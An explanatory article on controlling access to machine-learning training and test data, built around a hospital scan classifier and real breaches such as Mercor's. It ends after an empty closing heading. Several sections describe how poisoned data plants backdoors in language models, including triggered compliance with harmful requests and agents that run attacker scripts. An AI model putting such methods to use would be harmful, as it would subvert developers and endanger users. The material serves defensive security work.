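# Access control for the training and test data of machine-learning systems

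## What does it mean to control access to training and test data?

Access control for machine-learning data means deciding and enforcing which people and programs may read, add, change or delete the data behind a model. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Its makers then measure its performance on a test set, a smaller collection of examples kept out of training. Anyone who can alter the training data can therefore influence the model, while changes to the test set can affect what other people believe about it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, is based on the same reasoning that an attacker who controls the data can steer the model's decisions.

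*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), states the control in one sentence: "Protect all training, testing, fine-tuning, and aligning data from unauthorized access and modification." This is hard to do because many people handle a dataset, and most of them need some access to do their jobs.

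### The path of the data

Suppose a hospital group wants a model to sort chest scans into urgent and not urgent, so that its radiologists can look at the urgent ones first. It has about a million labelled scans and a test set of 1,000 scans. A data engineer runs the systems that move and store the scans. An outside firm labels them. Data scientists build the model, and a separate evaluation team tests it. Two programs also work on the data: an automated training job and an AI coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code for the data scientists.

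The data engineer's software first copies scans from each hospital's archive into a common store. Staff at the labelling firm then open each scan and mark it as urgent or not. That mark, the label, is the answer the model will learn to give, so the firm greatly influences the result even though it never works on the model directly.

Next, the data scientists and their coding agent clean the data. They remove duplicates and unreadable images, repair file formats and correct labels that are plainly wrong. Changing and deleting records is routine at this step, and a single faulty script can affect all million records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out in its *Machine learning principles* that because datasets rarely stay the same during development, it is hard to tell a malicious change from a legitimate update.

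A script then splits the scans into three groups. The model learns from the training set. The data scientists use the validation set during development to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They are supposed to leave the test set alone until the end, but whoever writes or runs the splitting script can see all three groups during the split.

During training, the job gives the model a scan, measures how far the model's prediction is from the label (the loss), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the loss. It repeats this across the training set, usually many times, and no person needs to be present. The job must be able to read the training and validation sets and write out a model, but it does not need to write to the data.

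Testing is simpler. The evaluation team runs the finished model on the 1,000 test scans and counts how many of its answers match the labels, which are in effect the answer key. If 930 matched, the reported accuracy would be 93 per cent.

Data is stored during each of these steps and after the last one. Each step tends to leave copies in backups and working folders, and a copy of a patient's scan is as sensitive as the original. Some copies are worth keeping. Booth and colleagues suggest storing the data securely for later reference where feasible, and an investigator who suspects tampering will want the version the model learned from.

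In practice, data from a model's use often goes back into its training. If the hospitals feed radiologists' corrections into the next round of training, every radiologist who clicks "not urgent" has a small influence on the next model, even without an account on the data store. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine-learning components, describes an image-sharing site where users can press a button to report violent pictures. If the site trains its moderation model on those reports, users can shift the model by deliberately reporting harmless pictures. NSA asks organisations to handle user feedback to the same security standard as training data.

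The data for a large language model follows a similar path, but with more stages. Developers typically start with a huge body of text, much of it from the web, then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use people's ratings of its answers to adjust how it responds. The text, examples and ratings are all training data. NCSC notes that several models may learn from one dataset, and one model from several datasets. If the hospital group carelessly sets a permission on one collection of scans, it could therefore affect models that nobody had considered.

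### Two meanings of "test data"

Security researchers also use "test data" to mean the inputs that a model receives once it is in use, rather than a test set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's widely used vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, lists "testing data control", the power to alter those inputs, among the powers that an attacker may have. In the hospital, such an attacker would alter a new patient's scan on its way to the model, leaving the 1,000 scans in the evaluation team's store unchanged. The usage probably comes from laboratory work, where held-out examples stand in for the inputs that a deployed model will receive.

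Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. (A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger.) "Testing data" here means the inputs given to the working model, not the test set. The attacker plants the trigger in the training data and later gives the model an input that contains it, without needing access to the evaluation team's files. Elsewhere in the same document, "testing" means the checks that developers make before they deploy a model, so even a careful reader could confuse the two meanings.

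For access control, the relevant sense of "test data" is the held-out test set. Booth and colleagues must also mean this by "testing" data, since they exclude the operation of deployed systems from their scope. Tampering with a scan on its way to a working model is a real problem, but permissions on stored datasets do little to prevent it.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers group most of their goals for data under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can see the data. Integrity means that only those with permission can change the data, and only in approved ways. Availability means that the system keeps working for those who need it.

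People tend to forget that data must be changed only in approved ways. The US statutory definition of integrity, which *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* reproduces, includes guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and someone authorized to log in can still make an improper change. For example, an employee of the labelling firm who deliberately marks urgent scans as not urgent damages the integrity of the data, even though the employee's permissions allow the change.

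The hospital group needs both confidentiality and integrity. The scans are medical records, so confidentiality matters for the patients' sake. The labels reveal little on their own, but the model's quality depends on them, so they mainly need integrity. A team that trains on a public dataset doesn't need to keep it confidential, but still has to know that nobody has altered its copy. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of all training and test data, but monitoring confidentiality only for data that is not public.

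Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists would say "confidentiality". Their "integrity violation" concerns the model's behaviour: an attacker makes the model give the answers the attacker wants. The attacker can do this by tampering with the training data or by altering the inputs to a working model, which leaves the stored data unchanged.

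### Identity, authentication and authorisation

NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *access control* from official documents. The most useful is "the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects". The subject is whoever or whatever makes a request, and the object here is a dataset or part of one.

Suppose the AI coding agent asks the data store to overwrite the file of labels. The request comes with an identity, in this case an account name. The store first checks that the identity is genuine, perhaps with a password or a cryptographic key, which is called authentication. It then checks whether that identity may make that kind of change to that file, which is called authorisation. The store carries out the request or refuses it, and a well-run store also logs what happened. Without authentication, anybody could claim to be the data engineer. Authorisation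 is needed as well because every employee with a valid password could otherwise do anything.

Programs, like people, need identities. Another definition in NIST's glossary covers privileges for "a user, program, or process", and engineers call a program's identity a service account. The hospital's training job would have one. The coding agent should have one too, though it is easy to let the agent run under the account of the data scientist who started it. The store then cannot distinguish the agent from the scientist, and the agent can do whatever the scientist can do. *Security and Privacy* describes this limit more generally. Software works with accounts, and has only the information about the people behind them that its sensors and inputs provide. For example, someone who logs in with a stolen password looks the same to the software as the password's owner.

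Authorisation is far more useful when it treats reading, adding, changing and deleting as separate rights. A person who can read a scan can usually also copy it to a place where the store's permissions no longer apply, such as a laptop. The labelling firm needs to read scans and add labels, but it does not need to alter images. The harm from deletion is easy to underestimate. If someone removes only the difficult urgent cases, every remaining record is still true, but the model will learn a misleading picture of urgent cases.

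Storage systems can enforce these distinctions strictly. NSA recommends, where feasible, a database that accepts new entries and never overwrites old ones. Someone who crops or resizes an image for lasting use adds the altered version as a new entry, with a note of the change. The agencies acknowledge that owners may still have to delete old material that is no longer relevant, so somebody must hold the right to delete, even if that right becomes rare.

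Even perfect file permissions do not fully control access to training data, because a trained model carries the data's influence and some of its content wherever people use the model.

### Access control among other risk controls

Access control is one of many risk controls. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk" and notes that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

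A common way to sort controls is by when they act. *Security Controls*, a US government training text from FedVTE, describes preventive controls as those that stop a harmful event from happening, as a lock does. Detective controls reveal and report the event, and corrective controls repair the problem or limit further damage. For the hospital group, a rule that keeps the labelling firm's accounts out of the test set is preventive. A nightly program that looks for unexpected changes to the labels is detective. Restoring last week's labels and retraining the model is corrective, although FedVTE would class restoring a backup as recovery, a separate category.

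Access control is mainly preventive, but it can also be detective or corrective. According to ISO27001security, a website about the ISO/IEC standards, each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002 is tagged with one or more of these three categories. A data store's log of every request helps investigators detect misuse, and withdrawing an account's rights after an incident is corrective.

This kind of prevention works against people and programs that lack permission, but everyone in the hospital example has permission for something. If a labeller deliberately marks scans wrongly, or a bug makes the coding agent delete good records, the data store carries out the request because it comes from a valid account with the right permissions. Careful permissions can still limit the damage. Where an organisation cannot vet its labellers, NCSC suggests splitting the dataset into segments so that no single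 labeller has access to all of it. A labeller with access to 10,000 of the hospital's million scans can spoil at most one per cent of the labels. The hospital would need something other than access control to find those labels, such as a second labeller's opinion on a sample of the same scans. It would also need an earlier version of the labels that it has reason to trust, so that it could undo the changes.

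## What can someone do who can change the training data?

Someone who can change a model's training data can make the model worse in general, make it wrong about cases they choose, or give it a backdoor to use later. Security researchers call all three data poisoning. How much someone can achieve depends on their permissions, and Vassilev and colleagues describe two conditions that translate well into permissions. An attacker with "training data control" can insert or modify some training examples, while one under a "label limit" can do the same but cannot choose the labels.

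In the hospital group, an employee of the labelling firm can set labels but cannot change images. The data engineer's software brings in images that other people will label, so anyone who takes it over controls the images but not their labels, a restriction known as a label limit. The data scientists' cleaning scripts can change both images and labels. Vassilev and colleagues leave deletion out of their definition, although removing well-chosen records can also skew a model.

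### Kinds of poisoning and the permissions they need

Lowering the model's overall quality takes the least skill. A labeller who marks scans at random, or swaps "urgent" and "not urgent", needs only the right to set labels. Vassilev and colleagues call this label flipping, and caution that it may require changing a large percentage of the data. The attack is also fairly easy to notice, because accuracy on the test set drops.

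This kind of damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the training text was corrupt. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text, which measures how badly a model predicts what comes next. The relative increase in perplexity from the corrupt text roughly followed C × ε^a, which approaches zero as ε does. C and a are fitted numbers that vary with the model's size and the length of training.

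An attack on chosen cases requires changing far fewer records. A labeller who wants the model to miss collapsed lungs can mark the scans that show one as "not urgent" and label everything else honestly. If three of the 1,000 test scans show a collapsed lung and the model gets all three wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is probably too small to cause alarm. The right to set labels is again enough, if the labeller sees the relevant scans.

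An attacker usually has to do more to plant a backdoor. In the classic version, which Vassilev and colleagues trace to the 2017 BadNets attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to the answer they want. In the hospital, the attacker could add a white square to the corner of some urgent scans and label them "not urgent". The model learns to connect the square with that label. Its accuracy on the test set hardly changes, because no test scan has the square, but anyone who can put the square on a new patient's scan can move that patient down the queue.

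To insert a trigger, an attacker must be able to alter or add images as well as set labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, so a trigger can be something that already occurs in the images. An attacker who can only set labels could use a trigger of this kind. For example, if one hospital's scanner prints a distinctive stamp on its images, a labeller could mark that scanner's urgent scans as "not urgent" without altering any image.

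Someone who can only add unlabelled scans can also attack the model, even if every label is correct. They could put the white square only on scans that really are not urgent. The labellers would label these correctly, and the model might still learn that the square means "not urgent". Another method makes tiny changes to a harmless scan until, in the model's internal representation, it closely resembles a particular urgent scan that the attacker wants the model to miss. The harmless scan keeps its true label, and training on it makes the model more likely to classify the urgent one as harmless too. Vassilev and colleagues note that these "clean-label" backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. However, a second labeller would not expose them, because both labellers would agree.

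### How many records does a backdoor need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch and found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies of large language models had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, for example 0.1 per cent. Since larger models learn from more text, this implied that an attacker would need more poisoned documents to attack a larger model.

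Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every version three times.

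Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

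The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The poison worked about as well on the largest model, even though its share of the training data was less than a twentieth as large.

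The team then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the new data was poisoned, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern with smaller numbers. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how well the attack worked. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

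Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors to different degrees. In Pythia, continued pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor but did not remove it. In Llama, the success rate fell almost to zero when the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean ones. Examples that taught the exact opposite of the backdoor were especially effective. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent. A defender would have to know or guess what the backdoor does to write such examples.

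Permissions should set a numerical limit on how many records one account can change. Confining each labeller to 10,000 of the hospital's scans limits the damage to the model's average quality, but 10,000 is still forty times the number of records that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest models. Cleaning scripts need such limits even more than people do, because they touch every record.

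No particular limit on unreviewed changes per account is safe in itself. In one set of tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, an attack needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80 per cent success, depending only on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. Attackers can also work together, or one person can control several accounts. A limit of 50 changes would make an attack slower and more visible but would not rule it out.

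### How far does the number carry over?

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that success with 250 documents does not prove that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more ambitious backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script chosen by the attacker. When 0.1 per cent of the text (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of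 prompts, and the smallest, with 600 million parameters, on 13.1 per cent.

A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger. In the run that Hu and colleagues used for comparison, it succeeded on 20 per cent of prompts at the full dose. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, it succeeded on only 1.4 per cent, though that figure comes from a single run. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the trigger.

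Hu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on whether a backdoor lasts. The 92.7 per cent was measured after three stages of clean training, which had hardly reduced it. Hu and colleagues say the earlier study by Souly and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can survive such training. But Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess realistic post-training, and in their small test on Pythia, post-training almost erased the backdoor.

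Larger models do not appear to be harder to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning that uses little compute, found that a 7-billion-parameter model reliably learned a backdoor from 15 poisoned examples, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 23. The figure for the larger model comes from only three runs.

None of this applies directly to a small classifier like the hospital's. For such models, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a fraction π of the data. In a simple linear model, the required strength grows as 1/√π, so an attacker who controls a hundredth as much of the data needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, it grows only as 1/π^(1/4), so the same attacker needs a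 trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The exact result holds for a single artificial neuron on idealised data, but small networks trained on standard image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features.

If the hospital's dataset grew a hundredfold while the attacker could still alter only 250 scans, the white square would therefore have to be about three times as conspicuous. A smaller share of altered scans still gives a classifier some protection, though less than the linear estimate suggests.

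### Clean data can strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding good data strengthens the effect of bad data instead of weakening it. One of their experiments used a small network that reads handwritten digits, which is closer to the hospital's model than a chatbot is.

In one experiment, researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They fine-tuned a network on these images and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. When they then tested the network on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, it misread 9.8 per cent of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3 per cent of the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s a 7.

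The likely reason is that the poisoned images alone are ambiguous. Every digit from 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning data has both the patch and the label "7", so the network can learn to predict the label from the digit's shape and ignore the patch. Once clean images of the same digits are added, only the patch predicts the label. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead did not reduce the ambiguity, and the figure fell to 6.2 per cent.

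The effect also appeared in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on only those lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

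Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of this. The fraction L of the unwanted behaviour that the trained model shows after the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison exactly. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76 per cent. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data is added, and this limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

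Clean data does not always have this effect. When general instruction data replaced the matching lists, the models produced no German, and very large amounts of clean data weakened the backdoor again once a typical training batch held less than one poisoned example. The language models were small, and the team built the poison itself. Even so, the result undermines an obvious safeguard, which is to test a new set of labels by training a trial model on that set alone. If the hospital group did this, the trial model might behave well, and the backdoor might appear only after the group added the set to its other scans.

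### Have insiders done this in practice?

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, and they list only a few documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted doctored ransomware samples to confuse the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, so the attackers didn't need an employee's account. We can't tell from these cases how often insiders tamper with training data, because an employer might never notice a working backdoor and might prefer not to announce one.

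One insider case became public in 2024, at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. According to an internal notice described by Marketing-Interactive, the intern attacked the tasks in June and July by writing and modifying code, out of anger at how the team shared its resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, as TechNode (2024) reported.

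The fullest account of the method comes from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, as relayed by Wu (2024). Jiemian reported that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to inject destructive code into the team's shared models. Training became unstable, and the engineers could not work out why. Fortune (2024) reported that social media posts put the damage at up to $10 million, but ByteDance called such figures exaggerated and said that its commercial projects were unaffected. These accounts describe tampering with code and shared models, and none mentions altered training data.

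Strict permissions on the dataset would probably not have stopped that intern. Vassilev and colleagues treat control of the source code as a separate capability, and note that an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor. The hospital's training job reads the scans by running code that the data scientists can edit. A data scientist without permission to change any records could still add a line that swaps some labels as the job loads them, leaving the labels in the data store unchanged.

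## What is lost if the wrong people can read the training data?

Reading training data does not change the model, so no test of the model will reveal that someone has read the data. Reading is also harder to undo than tampering. The hospital group can restore last week's labels if someone alters them, but it cannot recall a copy of its scans that someone has downloaded.

If an unauthorised person reads the data, the people it describes may be harmed, the organisation may lose trade secrets or breach a contract or licence, and later attacks may become easier. Leaking a particular dataset may cause only one of these four losses.

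### People, secrets, contracts and later attacks

In the hospital's case, the patients have the most to lose. One leaked record is enough to harm a patient, because a chest scan can reveal an illness that the patient has told nobody about, and scan files often include a name and date of birth.

Insiders can cause harm too. In June 2026 Meta paused a programme that logged employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. Anyone at the company could read the sensitive data it had collected, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta learned of the flaw on 18 June, and its first patch failed to secure the data, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. Narrower permissions would have prevented most of the exposure, since few employees can have needed their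 colleagues' keystrokes.

Leaked training data can also expose trade secrets. A competitor with the hospital group's million labelled scans could train a similar model without paying anyone to label them. The competitor could also learn from the dataset how the group trains its models, such as which rare conditions it collected extra scans of and how it told labellers to handle doubtful cases. A large language model's fine-tuning examples and the ratings of its answers show fairly directly what behaviour the developer wants and which weaknesses the developer is trying to fix.

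Unauthorized access to training data can breach a contract even if it harms no one and reveals no secret. Suppose a hospital gave a group its scans on the condition that only the project's staff would see them. If a data scientist from another project opens the folder out of curiosity, the group has broken its agreement. The hospital may then demand its scans back, which is a problem if a model has already been trained on them.

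Finally, knowledge of the data makes other attacks stronger. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows, and their worst case, the "white-box" attack, assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Someone who can read the hospital's scans but not change them could look for a marking that would make a good trigger, then bribe a labeller to mislabel the scans that carry it. They could also train their own copy of the model and practise altering scans until the copy misreads them. Alterations that cause errors in one model often cause them in another trained on similar data.

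### When does reading do no harm?

If the scans come from a public collection, the hospital group needs to protect only their integrity. It has to assume that attackers have studied the scans, because its own access permissions cannot prevent that.

A developer's choices about how to use public data may still be secret. Two developers can start with the same web pages and produce very different models because they discard different pages and repeat others in different proportions. The list of pages a developer keeps and the weight it gives each source can be worth more to a competitor than the text itself. A developer could sensibly let all its staff read the text but restrict the much smaller files that record those choices. The same applies to private labels on public images.

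### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor therefore held its contractors' personal records, its own software and at least some information about what competing developers wanted their models to learn.

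The attack on Mercor began with software that had nothing to do with its datasets. A hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public site from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates this to 24 March 2026 and puts the time online at about 40 minutes. (The Next Web gives 27 March, which does not fit Mercor's own dates.)

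On any computer that installed one of these versions, the malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and similar credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attackers could then try the credentials elsewhere. By 1 April, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported that the attackers had been surveying victims' cloud accounts.

Mercor was one of the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors dated 25 June, states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information. The malicious package that opened this access was online for less than an hour.

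The size of the theft is less certain. Mercor (2026) announced on the same day that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that no employee data was involved. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ had claimed to have stolen as much as four terabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

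*Mercor Data Breach*, a page about the case by the law firm Hausfeld, lists the allegedly stolen data as about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and other internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. These figures come from a legal complaint that cites public reporting, so they don't independently confirm the gang's claim. Another lawsuit put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. That is under one per cent of five million, so both Mercor's description and the plaintiffs' number could be accurate.

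AI developers worried more about their own secrets. According to The Next Web, WIRED reported in April that the breach might have exposed how Mercor's clients select data, instruct labellers and plan their training. Mercor later neither confirmed this nor fully ruled it out. The company said the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It shared the detailed findings only with the customers concerned.

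Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, according to The Next Web. Anthropic declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026). Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to contradict Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

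The breach does not seem to have done Mercor much lasting commercial damage. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, and that its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The contractors are worse off, because a stolen Social Security number can be useful to a thief for much longer than the two years of free credit monitoring Mercor offered those affected.

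Mercor also faced at least seven class actions within weeks. According to Bindley, plaintiffs alleged that the company gave its clients data collected by monitoring contractors' computers, and that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If they were true, Mercor would have misused data it could already read, and tighter permissions against outsiders would not have prevented that.

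### Did the breach help later attackers?

Halborn's *Explained* (2026), a security firm's analysis of the hack, claims that the stolen data included Anthropic's naming conventions for its tools. Unauthorised users supposedly used these to work out how to reach Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. The claim is unconfirmed, but a naming scheme could plausibly help an intruder, and few people would think to classify it as sensitive.

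Better evidence comes from LiteLLM itself. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. An attacker compromised the library again in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces this attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents.

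LiteLLM noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file, but did not revoke the key, so it still worked for anyone who already had a copy. Five months later the attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, and published another malicious version. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Training datasets can contain such keys too, particularly when developers collect source code or copy whole working folders.

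### What could narrower permissions have done for Mercor?

Locking Mercor's computers to an earlier version of LiteLLM would have kept the malicious code out, because people who stayed on an earlier version were safe. Tighter permissions on Mercor's datasets would not have blocked the code.

Narrower permissions could have limited what the thieves reached with the stolen credentials. A program that passes requests to AI services has no obvious need to read interview recordings or passport scans. If the computers running it had held only the credentials for that task, the thieves would have needed another way to reach the other data. Mercor's public statements do not identify the credentials that the intruder used, so it is hard to judge how much data this would have protected. Mercor later tightened its cloud policies and began replacing all its keys regularly, which suggests that it saw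 room for improvement in both areas.

The clients' secrets are harder to protect this way, because the experts who write examples for an AI developer, and the staff who check their work, have to read that developer's instructions. Mercor could limit each person to one client's project, but that person would still see the client's instructions. Clients who kept the work on their own platforms were better protected, since an intruder in Mercor's systems would not find work that Mercor had never stored. Even then, secrets could still leak through the trained model.

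### Microsoft's storage link

A single careless permission can expose data even when nobody breaks in. Microsoft's AI researchers posted a download link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to share training data and image-recognition models with the public. In 2023 the security company Wiz disclosed that the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that these included passwords, private keys, more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of two employees' workstations.

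The link was a "shared access signature", a web address with permissions built into it. The storage system checks that the link's signature is valid, but not the user's identity. Whoever creates the link decides which files it covers and whether users can change them or only read them. According to TechTarget, the researchers could have limited their link to particular files, but it covered the whole storage account. The exposure began in July 2020, according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, and Microsoft closed it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

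Microsoft researchers kept private messages, passwords and keys in the same account as the training data. The messages exposed the employees who wrote them, and the passwords and keys could have let a reader into other systems. Nobody lost anything by reading the training data itself, which Microsoft had meant to publish.

The link also threatened the integrity of the files. Best of AI's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a summary of Wiz's findings, notes that it gave "full control", so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite files. An attacker could have replaced one of the public models with a backdoored version or added a few hundred poisoned examples to the training data. Anyone who then downloaded the files from Microsoft's official link would have received the attacker's version and had little reason to doubt it.

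The researchers made two mistakes by sharing a link that opened the whole account and gave full control over it. Making the link read-only would have protected the public models from tampering but still leaked the passwords. Limiting it to the public folder would have kept the passwords private, but strangers could still have rewritten the models.

Someone has to get both settings right each time they create a link. Ami Luttwak of Wiz therefore advises against using such links to share files from a private account and recommends putting public data in a separate account, CybersecAsia reports. A link that covers too much would then expose only files that were already public, although it would still have to be read-only to keep strangers from changing them.

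## Why does the test set need its own, tighter limits?

The hospital group relies on its 1,000 test scans to decide whether the model is good enough for patients. These scans need tighter limits than the million training scans, partly because there are so few of them and partly because they no longer measure the model reliably once it has been trained on them or its developers know what they contain.

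### Changing, reading and memorising the test

Suppose the model labels 930 of the 1,000 test scans correctly. Someone who deletes 50 of the 70 scans it got wrong raises its measured accuracy from 93 to 97.9 per cent (930 out of 950). Deleting 50 scans from the training set would hardly affect the model's average quality. Someone could also change the labels of 20 missed scans to match the model's answers, which would raise the score from 93 to 95 per cent. Both edits raise the reported score without changing the model the hospitals get. The program that compares answers with labels and the file of results need the same protection, because editing either could have the same effect.

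Read access does damage more slowly, and usually by accident. A data scientist who can open the test scans might notice that the model missed several patients with pacemakers, add more pacemaker scans to the training data and test again. This would be good practice with the validation set. But after twenty rounds with the test set, the data scientist has fitted the model to the quirks of those 1,000 scans, which researchers call test-set overfitting. The score is then a poor guide to how well the model will work on next month's patients.

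Contamination means that test examples or their answers reach the model before the test. It can happen even if nobody looks at the test set. If a script splits medical scans at random, two nearly identical scans of one patient, taken a day apart, may be separated, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set avoids this.

Contamination raises the scores of weak models most, which makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. If a model's true accuracy is a, and it has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the test, its expected score is a + c × (1 − a). When c is 30 per cent, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent has an expected score of 93 per cent, while one with a true accuracy of 50 per cent has an expected score of 65 per cent.

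### How much do scores give away?

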